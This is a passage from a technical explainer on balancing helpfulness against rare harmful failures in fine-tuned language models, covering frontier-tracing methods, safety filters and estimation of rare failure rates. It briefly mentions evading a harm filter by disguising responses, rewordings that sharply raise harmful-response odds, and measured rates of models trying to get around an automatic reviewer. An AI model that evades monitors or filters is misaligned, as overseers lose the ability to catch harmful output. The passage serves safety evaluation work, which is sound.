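CVaR can therefore create a dent in the frontier that randomizing between models cannot remove. With a penalty of 10 helpfulness points per percentage point of failures, the middle model scores 54 and the bold and cautious models score 50 each, so the weighted sum selects the middle model. If the developer penalizes CVaR instead, the middle model beats the bold one only when the penalty is more than 25 points per unit of CVaR, and it beats the cautious one only when the penalty is less than about 17. No penalty meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects the middle model, although it is undominated and has a lower failure probability than a random choice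 between the other two with the same helpfulness.

A threshold such as the value at risk, here the smallest loss that at most 1% of responses exceed, behaves less predictably. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it is neither convex nor concave under mixing. If a failure has a loss of 1, any other response has a loss of 0, and the bold model fails 1.5% of the time, using a fair coin to choose between it and a model that never fails would lower the failure rate to 0.75% and the threshold from 1 to 0. If the bold model failed 3% of the time, the coin would lower the failure rate to 1.5%, but the threshold would stay at 1.

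Mixing also reduces the chance of at least one failure less than proportionally. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 requests has 5 expected failures over 50,000 requests and a 99.3% chance of at least one. Sending half of the traffic to a model that never fails halves the expected number to 2.5, but the chance of at least one failure is still 91.8%, compared with 49.7% on the straight line between the two models. To lower it to 50%, the developer would have to send about 86% of requests to the safe model.

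Tossing a single coin to choose one model for all 50,000 requests would put the chance of at least one failure exactly on the line, at 49.7%. The expected number of failures would still be 2.5, and failures would occur only when the coin picks the riskier model. That might suit a developer worried about a single catastrophe, but it is no improvement for lesser harms.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

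Tchebycheff scalarization can reach undominated points inside a dent. It starts from an ideal score $z_i$ on each objective, usually the best that any model achieves on that objective alone, and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ \lambda_i\,\big(z_i-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

For the three models, the ideal is (10, 10). When both weights are ½, the largest weighted shortfall is $½ \times 10 = 5$ for A and C and $½ \times 6 = 3$ for B, so B wins. B wins for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

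If the developer can mix A and C, the same formula can select individual mixtures. A weight of 0.6 on helpfulness selects (6, 4), and a weight of 0.3 selects (3, 7). Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization partly for this reason, since a weighted sum cannot single out one point on a flat stretch of frontier. The developer still has to search for a suitable weight. *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) describes the weight corresponding to each frontier point as "specific but unknown".

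The maximum makes training awkward. Only the objective with the largest shortfall affects an update, and the objective in charge can switch abruptly. The formula can also tie between a frontier model and a dominated one that matches it on one measure. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) offers a faster alternative that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

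$$\min_\pi\ \mu\log\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(z_i-J_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right)$$

Every shortfall now counts, with the largest counting most, and this breaks the ties. $\mu$ controls how closely the formula follows the maximum. With equal weights and $\mu=1$, B scores 3.7 and the other two score 5.0, so B still has the lowest score and wins. With $\mu=10$, B scores 9.9 and the others 9.7, so B loses. A large $\mu$ makes the method behave much like a weighted sum, so it again misses points in the dent.

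The clearest tests on dented frontiers come from outside language models. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated city-planning problems, some with deliberately dented frontiers, and used the smooth method to train a policy that takes the weights as an input. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until the policy had produced more than five units of a good. The policy often produced too few, wasting resources. The team considers the smooth method more robust to dents than weighted sums, but found that it still struggled when the frontier was also broken into separate pieces.

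*Harmony Harness* (2026) applies Tchebycheff scalarization to the software around a language-model agent instead of the model's parameters. On one coding-security benchmark, the search found two undominated designs in its early rounds and a single design that was best on both objectives in its last. According to the paper, being able to reach dents matters only when the objectives conflict.

### Dynamic reward weighting

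Lu, Wang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change how it is applied during training. They tested two methods:

- **Rewarding progress on the frontier.** The developer chooses the weights as usual. After each update, the method measures how much the new checkpoint has enlarged the region that the frontier dominates. It multiplies the next rewards by 0.5 if there was no gain and by up to 2 if there was a large one.
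- **Adjusting the weights.** The method compares the direction in which each objective would push the model's parameters with the combined direction of all the objectives. An objective gains weight if its push is strong and helps the others.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly. With GRPO as the training algorithm, the second method compared with three fixed weightings as follows, averaged over each method's undominated checkpoints:

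| Weighting | Accuracy (%) | Response length (tokens) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favoring accuracy | 83.6 | 831 | 94.8 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0 | 861 | 96.0 |
| Fixed, favoring brevity and clarity | 83.5 | 842 | 95.0 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6 | 650 | 98.0 |

The adjusted weights also did better on all three measures with a second algorithm, REINFORCE. With a third, RLOO, they gave shorter and clearer responses, but accuracy was 1 percentage point lower than with the best fixed weighting. The first method's results were more mixed.

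These gains are useful, but they are not evidence of dents. A model that dominates another has a higher weighted sum for *every* set of positive weights, so if a fixed-weight run had found the best policy for its weights, no other policy could dominate it. The table therefore suggests that the fixed-weight runs had not finished optimizing, and that adjusting the weights made training more efficient. The second method also reached its frontier about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70, which fits this explanation. Three fixed weightings are also very few for three objectives.

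In the team's test closest to safety, the model had to write database code that was both correct and resistant to attack, and both methods found better tradeoffs than fixed weights. The methods helped least where the objectives conflicted most. On Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, for example, shorter math responses were consistently less accurate, and the methods brought only limited gains.

### Evidence of dents in fine-tuned language models

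Direct evidence of a dent would be an undominated model that lies inside the line between two others by more than measurement error and remains undominated after its neighbors are trained better. None of the language-model experiments described here establishes this for helpfulness and serious failures.

Zhong and colleagues come closest to testing for a dent. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and evaluated them at 11 weightings. The frontiers were smooth and bulged outward. That shape alone is little evidence against a dent, because a perfect sweep of weighted sums always produces an outward-bulging curve, with a gap wherever it skips a dent.

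Their comparison with Tchebycheff scalarization is more informative because that method could have found points in the gap. With DPO, weighted sums dominated a slightly larger region than Tchebycheff scalarization on both models tested (0.322 against 0.317, and 0.337 against 0.334), and their points were more evenly spread. Plaut's tool-use results do not show a clear dent either, since they fell roughly along a straight line.

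Weighted sums remain common in recent work, including *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trains one language model to follow many weightings. There is little evidence for abandoning weighted sums when the objectives are average scores. But Zhong and colleagues measured agreement with preference rankings and scores from reward models, and Plaut measured average ratings, so neither experiment covers rare failures. A dent is most likely when an objective is CVaR, because the convexity theorem does not apply to CVaR even if the model is perfectly flexible.

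A developer who uses weighted sums can still check for dents. If two neighboring weights produce models that are far apart on the frontier, the developer can train a few more models between those two, using a fixed penalty or a Tchebycheff target. Finer weights alone would not show whether the gap is a dent, because weighted sums miss the points inside a dent however closely the weights are spaced.

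## Getting many points without training a model for each

The direct way to draw a frontier is to train a separate model for each weight or limit, which is expensive. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness in six ways and recorded the processor time:

| Method | Points | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Garbled responses (%) |
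|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning run per weight | 5 | 2,273 | 0.378 | 35 |
| One DPO-style run per weight | 5 | 514 | 0.507 | 14 |
| Interpolating the parameters of two models | 11 | 924 | 0.361 | 31 |
| Averaging the predictions of two models | 11 | 924 | 0.355 | 50 |
| One model with target scores in the prompt | 11 | 132 | 0.633 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning on selected data (ParetoHqD) | 11 | 56 | 0.753 | 7 |

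Hypervolume is the area of the chart that a set of points dominates, so larger is better. A response counts as garbled if it repeats a phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words. Reinforcement learning took about 455 GPU hours per point, so 11 points would take about 5,000 GPU hours, or 26 days on eight GPUs.

Shortcuts produce real models or systems, so their points are achievable, but they may lie well inside the frontier. The best check is to train a model directly for the same balance and see whether it dominates the shortcut's point. A third of the responses from Gu and colleagues' direct runs were garbled, so those runs are a weak standard for this check. The experiments in this section measured average scores or refusal rates, never the probability of a rare failure, so each shortcut's effect on that probability has to be inferred from how the shortcut works.

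### Spacing the weights

Developers who pay for separate runs often waste some of them, because evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points. Suppose a model can either answer a borderline request in full, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, or respond cautiously, scoring 0 and 1. It starts out equally likely to do either, and training uses a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the trained model answers in full with probability

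$$p(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-1)/0.1}}$$

The weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give probabilities of about 0%, 0.7%, 50%, 99.3% and 100%, so five training runs have produced only three usefully different models. The developer would need weights of about 0.445 and 0.555 to get 25% and 75%.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, describe a way to find such weights. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the distance along the frontier from the point for weight 0 to the point for weight $w$, as a fraction of the frontier's whole length. For $N+1$ evenly spaced points, the developer needs the weights $w_n$ for which

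$$\Phi(w_n)=\frac{n}{N},\qquad n=0,1,\dots,N$$

Nobody knows $\Phi$ before training, so SURF estimates it along the way:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train each model briefly.
2. Measure the models' scores and add up the straight-line distances between neighbors, which gives an estimate of $\Phi$.
3. Choose new weights at equal distances, continue training the same models with those weights, and repeat.

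Because the models carry over from round to round, SURF needs no more training than an ordinary sweep. In a simulated treasure hunt that trades the value of the treasure against travel time, SURF reduced the ratio of the longest gap between neighboring points to the shortest from 17 with evenly spaced weights to 1.45, and roughly doubled the hypervolume. In a task that trades fishing against collecting wood, the ratio fell only from 1.75 to 1.12 and hypervolume barely changed, because evenly spaced weights already worked well.

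The one language-model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to summarize Reddit posts. The two objectives were summary quality and factual faithfulness, not safety. SURF cut the average gap ratio from 5.9 to 2.9 and raised hypervolume by 7%. The ratio varied greatly between batches of 64 prompts (standard deviation 5.4), so the exact improvement is uncertain.

When failures are rare, the spacing of SURF's points depends heavily on the units. In the first example of five checkpoints, the frontier ran from 55% to 70% helpfulness and from 5 to 40 failures per 100,000 requests. As fractions, helpfulness varies by 0.15 and the failure rate by 0.00035, so SURF would space the points almost entirely by helpfulness. Measuring failures on a logarithmic scale would fix this, because halving the failure rate would then always count as the same distance.

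SURF also assumes that the best model changes smoothly with the weight, so on its own it cannot fill dents or straight stretches of the frontier with points. However, Jiang and colleagues improved the spacing of points on two artificial frontiers with dents by combining SURF with Tchebycheff scalarization.

### Interpolating between two models

Ramé and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method, *rewarded soups*, in 2023. A developer trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety from the same starting point, then averages their parameters:

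$$\theta_w = w\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{safe}}$$

Every value of $w$ gives a new model without further training. Choosing between the two original models at random gives average scores on the straight line between theirs, while merging them can give scores above or below that line. If the merged model's scores fall below the line, choosing at random gives a better tradeoff.

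In Gu and colleagues' comparison, rewarded soups achieved nearly the same hypervolume as the direct runs with 41% of the processor time. They did worse in *SURF*. In the treasure hunt, the merged models were almost perfectly spaced but lay inside the frontier, with a hypervolume of 3.10 compared with 3.87 for SURF. On Reddit summaries, they were badly bunched, and their hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 3.76 for evenly spaced weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model and short training may be part of the reason.

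A later variant averages the two models' next-word predictions instead of their parameters. It requires running both models for every response. In Gu and colleagues' test, it had the lowest hypervolume, and half of its responses were garbled.

A merged model may also fail on requests that both of the models it was made from handle safely, because its behavior is not an average of theirs. Low failure rates in the two original models therefore do not guarantee a low rate in the merged model.

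### One model with an adjustable balance

A developer can instead train a single model that takes the desired balance as an input. Zhong and colleagues' model takes the weight on each objective, and Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned model takes the fraction of worst responses to focus on. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt. Reward models first score every response in the training data, and the language model then learns to produce each response when the prompt contains its scores. Users can then ask for, say, high harmlessness and moderate helpfulness.

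Rewards-in-Context took 132 GPU hours for all 11 points and achieved a much higher hypervolume than the reinforcement learning runs. Gu and colleagues identify two weaknesses. When one of two objectives has more than half the weight, the method always sets that objective's target to the highest score and varies only the other target, which restricts the tradeoffs it can reach. Also, most training responses have middling scores, so the model trains on few examples with very high or very low scores. On Reddit summaries, its points covered little of the frontier.

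Liu and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their adjustable model nearly matched separately trained ones. But if a single model learns a dangerous response from data for the least cautious setting, it may still give that response at a more cautious setting, though less often. Developers therefore need to measure failures at each setting they allow.

### Training on selected data

ParetoHqD reduces the cost of each model by using very little data. Reward models score the existing responses, and the method keeps those that no other response dominates, adding further layers until it has enough. For each desired balance $(\omega_1,\omega_2)$, it draws a line from the ideal point, where both scores are at their maximum, toward the point

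$$W_i = r_i^{\min} + \omega_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})$$

It then fine-tunes a model on the 100 responses nearest the line. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the line runs from (1, 1) toward (0.3, 0.7), so the shortfalls along it have a ratio of 7 to 3, the same ratio Tchebycheff scalarization is designed to produce. In a second stage, three of the new models generate responses to 10,000 prompts, and each model trains on 50 responses selected from these. Generating the responses takes most of the GPU time, and each further model adds less than one GPU hour.

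ParetoHqD had the best results in the comparison. A control experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that nearly all of its reduction in garbled responses came from using a small, high-scoring dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset garbled 35.7% of responses, compared with 6.7% for fine-tuning on the 100 responses with the highest *weighted sum* and 6.1% for the first stage of ParetoHqD. Gu and colleagues instead attribute the garbled responses of other methods to weighted sums.

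The line did help with coverage. When the team built a dataset with a dent in its frontier of responses, weighted sums selected no responses from the dent, and the resulting models were less varied. The convexity theorem doesn't apply here because it relies on mixing policies, and a dataset contains only individual responses.

ParetoHqD also builds its frontier from individual responses rather than models, and it compares responses to different requests. A good response to a harmless question can easily score well on both measures, but a careful refusal of a dangerous request scores poorly for helpfulness. The models for settings that favor helpfulness may therefore train on few or no such refusals, which could increase rare failures while average scores improve.

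### Saving checkpoints

A training run passes through many models on its way to the final one, and saving them costs almost nothing. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, did this for five models as part of a larger study with 130 runs. They tested each model on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. The results for two of the models, trained on 70% helpful responses and 30% refusals, were:

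| Model | Training step | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 50 | 39.9 | 98.2 |
| ALLaM | 100 | 25.2 | 93.7 |
| ALLaM | 200 | 19.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 50 | 26.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 200 | 39.8 | 97.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 313 | 32.6 | 96.7 |

No checkpoint in the table dominates another from the same run, so each of those runs gave three usable points. Across all five models, 12 of the 15 checkpoints were undominated within their own run. But the order of the checkpoints is hard to predict. ALLaM became steadily less cautious, while Qwen became more cautious and then partly shifted back.

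Some checkpoints lie inside the frontier formed by separate training runs. For ALLaM, a run with 90% helpful responses produced a model that refused 22.1% of harmless prompts and 94.6% of harmful ones, and this model dominates the step-100 checkpoint. For Qwen, however, the step-50 checkpoint was slightly better on both measures than one full run with 90% helpful responses. Checkpoints are therefore a good way to add points to a sweep without extra training, but they are a poor replacement for the sweep itself.

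A model can also fail to refuse a harmful prompt effectively without giving a harmful response. In a human audit, Zbib and colleagues examined 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals and found that only 25 were harmful or enabling. The others included partial refusals, confused responses and safe alternatives.

### Choosing a response after the model has written several

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harm as the model responds. In the main version of the method, LARA, the model writes several responses to each request, and the system returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ measures harm and $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. Changing $\lambda$ immediately moves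 the system to a new operating point.

To choose $\lambda$ for a given limit $\tau$ on average cost, LARA minimizes

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right]+\lambda\tau$$

The slope of $g$ is the limit $\tau$ minus the average cost of the best policy at a given cost multiplier, so it is zero where the average cost equals the limit. Raising the multiplier never raises the average cost, so a binary search finds the multiplier where the slope is zero. The search reuses one set of sampled responses and only reweights them, so trying another multiplier requires no new text.

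With 20 responses per request from Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

| Limit on average cost | Price of harm ($\lambda$) | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Impossible | – |

LARA met every achievable limit, far more accurately than Du and colleagues' adaptive method did in its sweep. But the helpfulness lost per unit of tightening rose tenfold between the last two achievable limits, because LARA can only choose among responses the model already writes. Safe RLHF, which changes the model, had a better tradeoff in the team's tests, so LARA's curve lies inside the frontier reachable by training.

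A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same ratings at penalty weights of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73), which suggests that it mostly rated general quality. That is plausible, but the learned scores may also exaggerate differences that matter little to users.

LARA's effect on rare failures depends on whether the cost model detects them. Suppose each response has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the cost model detects every dangerous response, LARA returns one only when all 20 sampled responses are dangerous, which almost never happens. If the cost model doesn't detect them and the reward model ranks them highest, LARA returns a dangerous response whenever the 20 include one, which raises the failure rate to about 2%. On requests where the model always fails, choosing among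 its responses does not help.

### Routing between a helpful model and a cautious rule

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, combine two decision-makers and adjust how often each one decides. They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two replies to each prompt. People labeled which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any violation in each from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept 3,552 cases in which the two replies differed in severity and the more helpful one was less safe.

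GPT-4.1 scored both replies for helpfulness from 0 to 1, with instructions to ignore safety. If one reply led by more than a threshold $\lambda$, the system chose it. Otherwise, the system applied a cautious rule and chose the reply with the lower severity label. With a threshold of 0.62, for example, the system chooses the first reply if the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, but applies the cautious rule if they are 0.9 and 0.4.

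The developer sets a budget $\alpha$ for the average *excess severity*, meaning how much worse the chosen reply is than the less severe one. The method then picks the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average excess severity on $n$ calibration examples and $B$ is the largest possible value. The formula adds one hypothetical example with the worst possible result. With 500 examples, $B=3$ and a budget of 0.30, the calibration average can be at most about 0.295. Expected excess severity on a new example is guaranteed to stay within the budget if that example comes from the same population as the calibration examples.

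Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment 30 times, each time with 500 examples for calibration and another 500 for testing:

| Budget | More helpful reply chosen (%) | Average excess severity | Decided by cautious rule (%) | Gain over random routing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 51.9 | 0.676 | 0 | – |
| 0.60 | 47.5 | 0.571 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 44.3 | 0.482 | 35.6 | 2.8 |
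| 0.40 | 39.3 | 0.379 | 51.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.30 | 32.5 | 0.245 | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.0 | 0.161 | 82.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 21.4 | 0.080 | 91.8 | 1.5 |
| Cautious rule alone | 15.6 | 0 | 100 | – |

Random routing between GPT-4.1 and the rule gives points on the straight line between the first and last rows. At an excess severity of 0.245, that line is at $15.6+36.3\times 0.245/0.676=28.8\%$, while Conformal Arbitrage reached 32.5%. Conformal Arbitrage stayed above the line and within the budget at every setting. It does better because it lets GPT-4.1 decide where GPT-4.1 predicts a large difference in helpfulness, which random routing ignores.

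The true frontier is probably much further out. GPT-4.1 picked the more helpful reply only 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a better scorer could pick it far more often. The severity and safety labels are also inconsistent with each other. The rule always chose the less severe reply, and in 15.6% of cases this was also the more helpful one. If the labels agreed, the way the cases were selected would have ruled this out.

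The cautious rule also uses labels that a deployed system would not have. A person or a safety model would have to judge severity instead, and would sometimes be wrong. The system only chose between two existing replies. In a separate test that traded cost against accuracy on factual questions, the method did slightly worse than random routing at the loosest budget.

Finally, the budget covers only average severity, so like other limits on an average it does not control the tail.

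### Moving the threshold of a safety filter

Many developers run a separate filter that scores each response for harm and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous responses but also more harmless ones, so varying it traces a tradeoff curve for the *whole system* without changing the model. Developers can change such filters after release, as Anthropic did with its biology filter.

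Take checkpoint D from the first example, with 70% helpfulness and 40 failures per 100,000 requests. The filter's error rates below are invented, and users never prefer a blocked response:

| Filter setting | Failures missed (%) | Harmless responses blocked (%) | System failures per 100,000 | System helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 40 | 70.0 |
| Loose | 60 | 0.1 | 24 | 69.9 |
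| Medium | 25 | 1 | 10 | 69.3 |
| Strict | 10 | 5 | 4 | 66.5 |

The developer can calculate every row from one set of responses that the filter has scored and people have judged. D with the medium filter dominates checkpoint B alone (64% helpfulness and 20 failures), and D with the strict filter dominates checkpoint A alone (55% and 5). Running the same filter on B at the medium setting would give about 63.4% helpfulness and 5 failures, which D with the strict filter also dominates. The best model to put behind a filter may therefore be a less cautious one, and the system's frontier is the outer edge of all combinations of model and filter setting.

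The model's own curve still matters because the failure rate returns to the original 40 per 100,000 for anyone who runs the model without the filter or learns to disguise harmful responses so that the filter misses them. A developer who reports only the system's curve hides how much of the safety depends on the filter.

Real filters can also behave less predictably than the table suggests. Zbib and colleagues switched on Llama Guard 3, which does not officially support Arabic, without varying its threshold. Before fine-tuning, one model, Fanar, refused fewer harmless prompts with the filter on (5.4%, down from 28.8%) and more harmful ones (82.2%, up from 74.7%). After fine-tuning, the filter lowered refusals of harmful prompts for four of the five models. Blocking more responses should not reduce refusals, so something else must have changed too. Perhaps the judge did not count the filter's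 messages as refusals.

Strict settings are also the hardest to measure. A million responses from checkpoint D would contain about 400 failures, and the strict filter would miss only about 40 of them. The filter is worst at detecting those 40, so a test population without them would make the system look safer than it is.

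## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

If a filter misses 4 failures per 100,000 requests, a test of 5,000 requests has an 82% chance of finding none. Estimating the failure rate well enough to place such a system on a frontier requires either a very large sample or a method that gets more information from each response.

### Counting failures

The plain method is to draw $n$ requests at random from the stated population, collect one response to each and count the failures. If there are none, the estimate is zero, but small positive rates are also compatible with the result. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of $n$ clean responses in a row falls to 5%:

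$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 10,000 responses contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million responses with no failures. A single failure among those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

When failures do occur, the exact binomial interval shows how uncertain the estimated rate is. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an estimate of 0.1% and a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The standard error after $k$ failures is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so reducing it to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures. If the failure rate is one in a million, observing that many takes about 100 million responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a rate of one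 in a billion would require about 100 billion.

Developers still mostly estimate the probability of a rare failure by counting failures in a sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives three examples involving OpenAI's models. For o1, the company ran a deception monitor over responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, or about 170 responses, which is enough to estimate fairly precisely how often it raises a flag. A study of a version of o4-mini found no cases of the target behavior in 2,800 runs, which rules out only rates above about 0.11%. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report published with the model) gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer, but that figure means little without the number of samples.

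The $3/n$ bound also assumes $n$ separate requests. Suppose a developer collects a million clean responses by sending 1,000 requests 1,000 times each. The bound would then be 3 in a million. But the concentrated model from earlier, which always fails on 0.1% of requests, has a 37% chance of producing no failures in this test, because a sample of 1,000 requests often contains none that it fails on. Unless the developer knows that failures are scattered, $n$ should be the number of different requests, which makes the bound 0.3%.

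### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common, counts them, and then corrects for having done so. The developer samples from a second model $q$, the *proposal*, which is a version of the original model altered to fail more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the original model $\pi$ was to produce it. For one request $x$, the estimated chance of failure is

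$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i)$$

where the $k$ responses $y_i$ come from the proposal and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Say the original model fails on this request once in 10,000 responses and the proposal fails half the time, with the same mix of failures. Every failure then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. If 50 of 100 responses are failures, the estimate is $50\times0.0002/100=0.0001$, which is correct.

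Yang and colleagues split the error of such an estimate into two parts. In relative terms, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)}$$

where $r$ is the proposal's failure rate and $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of failures differs from the original model's. In the example $r=0.5$ and $\chi^2=0$, so 100 responses give a standard error of 10%. Plain sampling is the special case in which the proposal is the original model. Then $r=0.0001$, and the same precision takes a million responses.

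Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to five open models and 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT. They first showed why a single response per request is not enough:

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt (%) | At least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
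| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The single attempt always used the model's most probable next word, while the 10,000 attempts were random samples. With few samples per request, the larger Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This would be expected if Llama's failures were spread over many requests and Qwen's were concentrated on fewer. Both rankings are valid, since the first is closer to the average failure probability and the second to what a persistent user could obtain.

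Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is least reliable at those low rates, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing yields only about one failure in 10,000 plain samples. The 95% interval for one failure runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the plain-sampling estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures.

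Because estimating each request's risk took little compute, they could test how much the wording matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the gap somewhat, but in plain sampling, the wordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful responses after fewer samples. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

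### When importance sampling misses a kind of failure

An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. It can still be badly wrong nearly every time. Take a model with two kinds of failure, and a proposal that is good at producing only one of them:

| Kind of failure | Chance under original model | Chance under proposal | Weight |
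|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Second | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 80 |

In 999 of 1,000 runs with 1,000 responses each, the second kind of failure never appears and the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining run it appears once, and the estimate jumps to 8%. The average over all runs is right, but a developer who does only one run will almost certainly get a stable, reassuring estimate that is far too low. The weights in such a run would all look alike, so the developer could not detect the error from them. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights cannot show whether the proposal covers failures that it never produced.

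This is a reason not to take extremely small estimates literally. Angell and colleagues used 1,000 responses to estimate a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request. It is safer to read such a number as "very rare among the failures this proposal can find".

The method did less well in an independent test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three categories of harmful request with Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 responses per estimate. The averages over five runs were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that the average of five plain samples of the same size would typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%. In two of the categories, the proposal produced harmful responses less often than the original model did, which suggests poor tuning in this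 test more than a flaw in the principle.

Their own method samples from the original model, without a proposal. It pauses the model at intervals while generating many responses, copies the unfinished responses that seem likely to end in a failure, and drops some of the others. The copies of a response split its weight equally, so ten copies of a response with weight 0.01 each have weight 0.001, and the total stays correct. On harmful requests, this method was no more accurate than plain sampling would have been. On a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

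The new method also has an advantage when a developer changes its definition of harm. Liu and colleagues collected samples under a narrow definition of toxic text and reused them to estimate the rate under a wider one. Angell and colleagues' method gave a rate 58% too low because its proposal distribution targeted only the original kind of failure. Three of the four versions of the new method were within about 2%. Developers often revise their policies, so importance samples collected under an old definition may not stay useful for long.

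Reichherzer and colleagues designed ALE specifically for fine-tuned models. It measures the failure rate in a version of the model that fails often and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned one, assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. Samples of 2,000 responses from each model, before and after fine-tuning, typically contain no failures, so they can't show whether fine-tuning helped. Finding out by counting failures took about 350,000 responses. In 41 tests, with failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Each estimate used at most about 1,000 labeled responses. This is accurate enough to place a checkpoint on a logarithmic failure axis, but not to distinguish two neighboring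 checkpoints.

Yang and colleagues estimated the smallest probabilities, down to one in a billion. The events they studied were mostly the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because its true probability can be calculated accurately. For GPT-2, the smaller of their two models, and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. Nobody has verified estimates this small for harmful responses, and checking them by counting harmful responses would be prohibitively expensive.

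### Forecasting the most dangerous request

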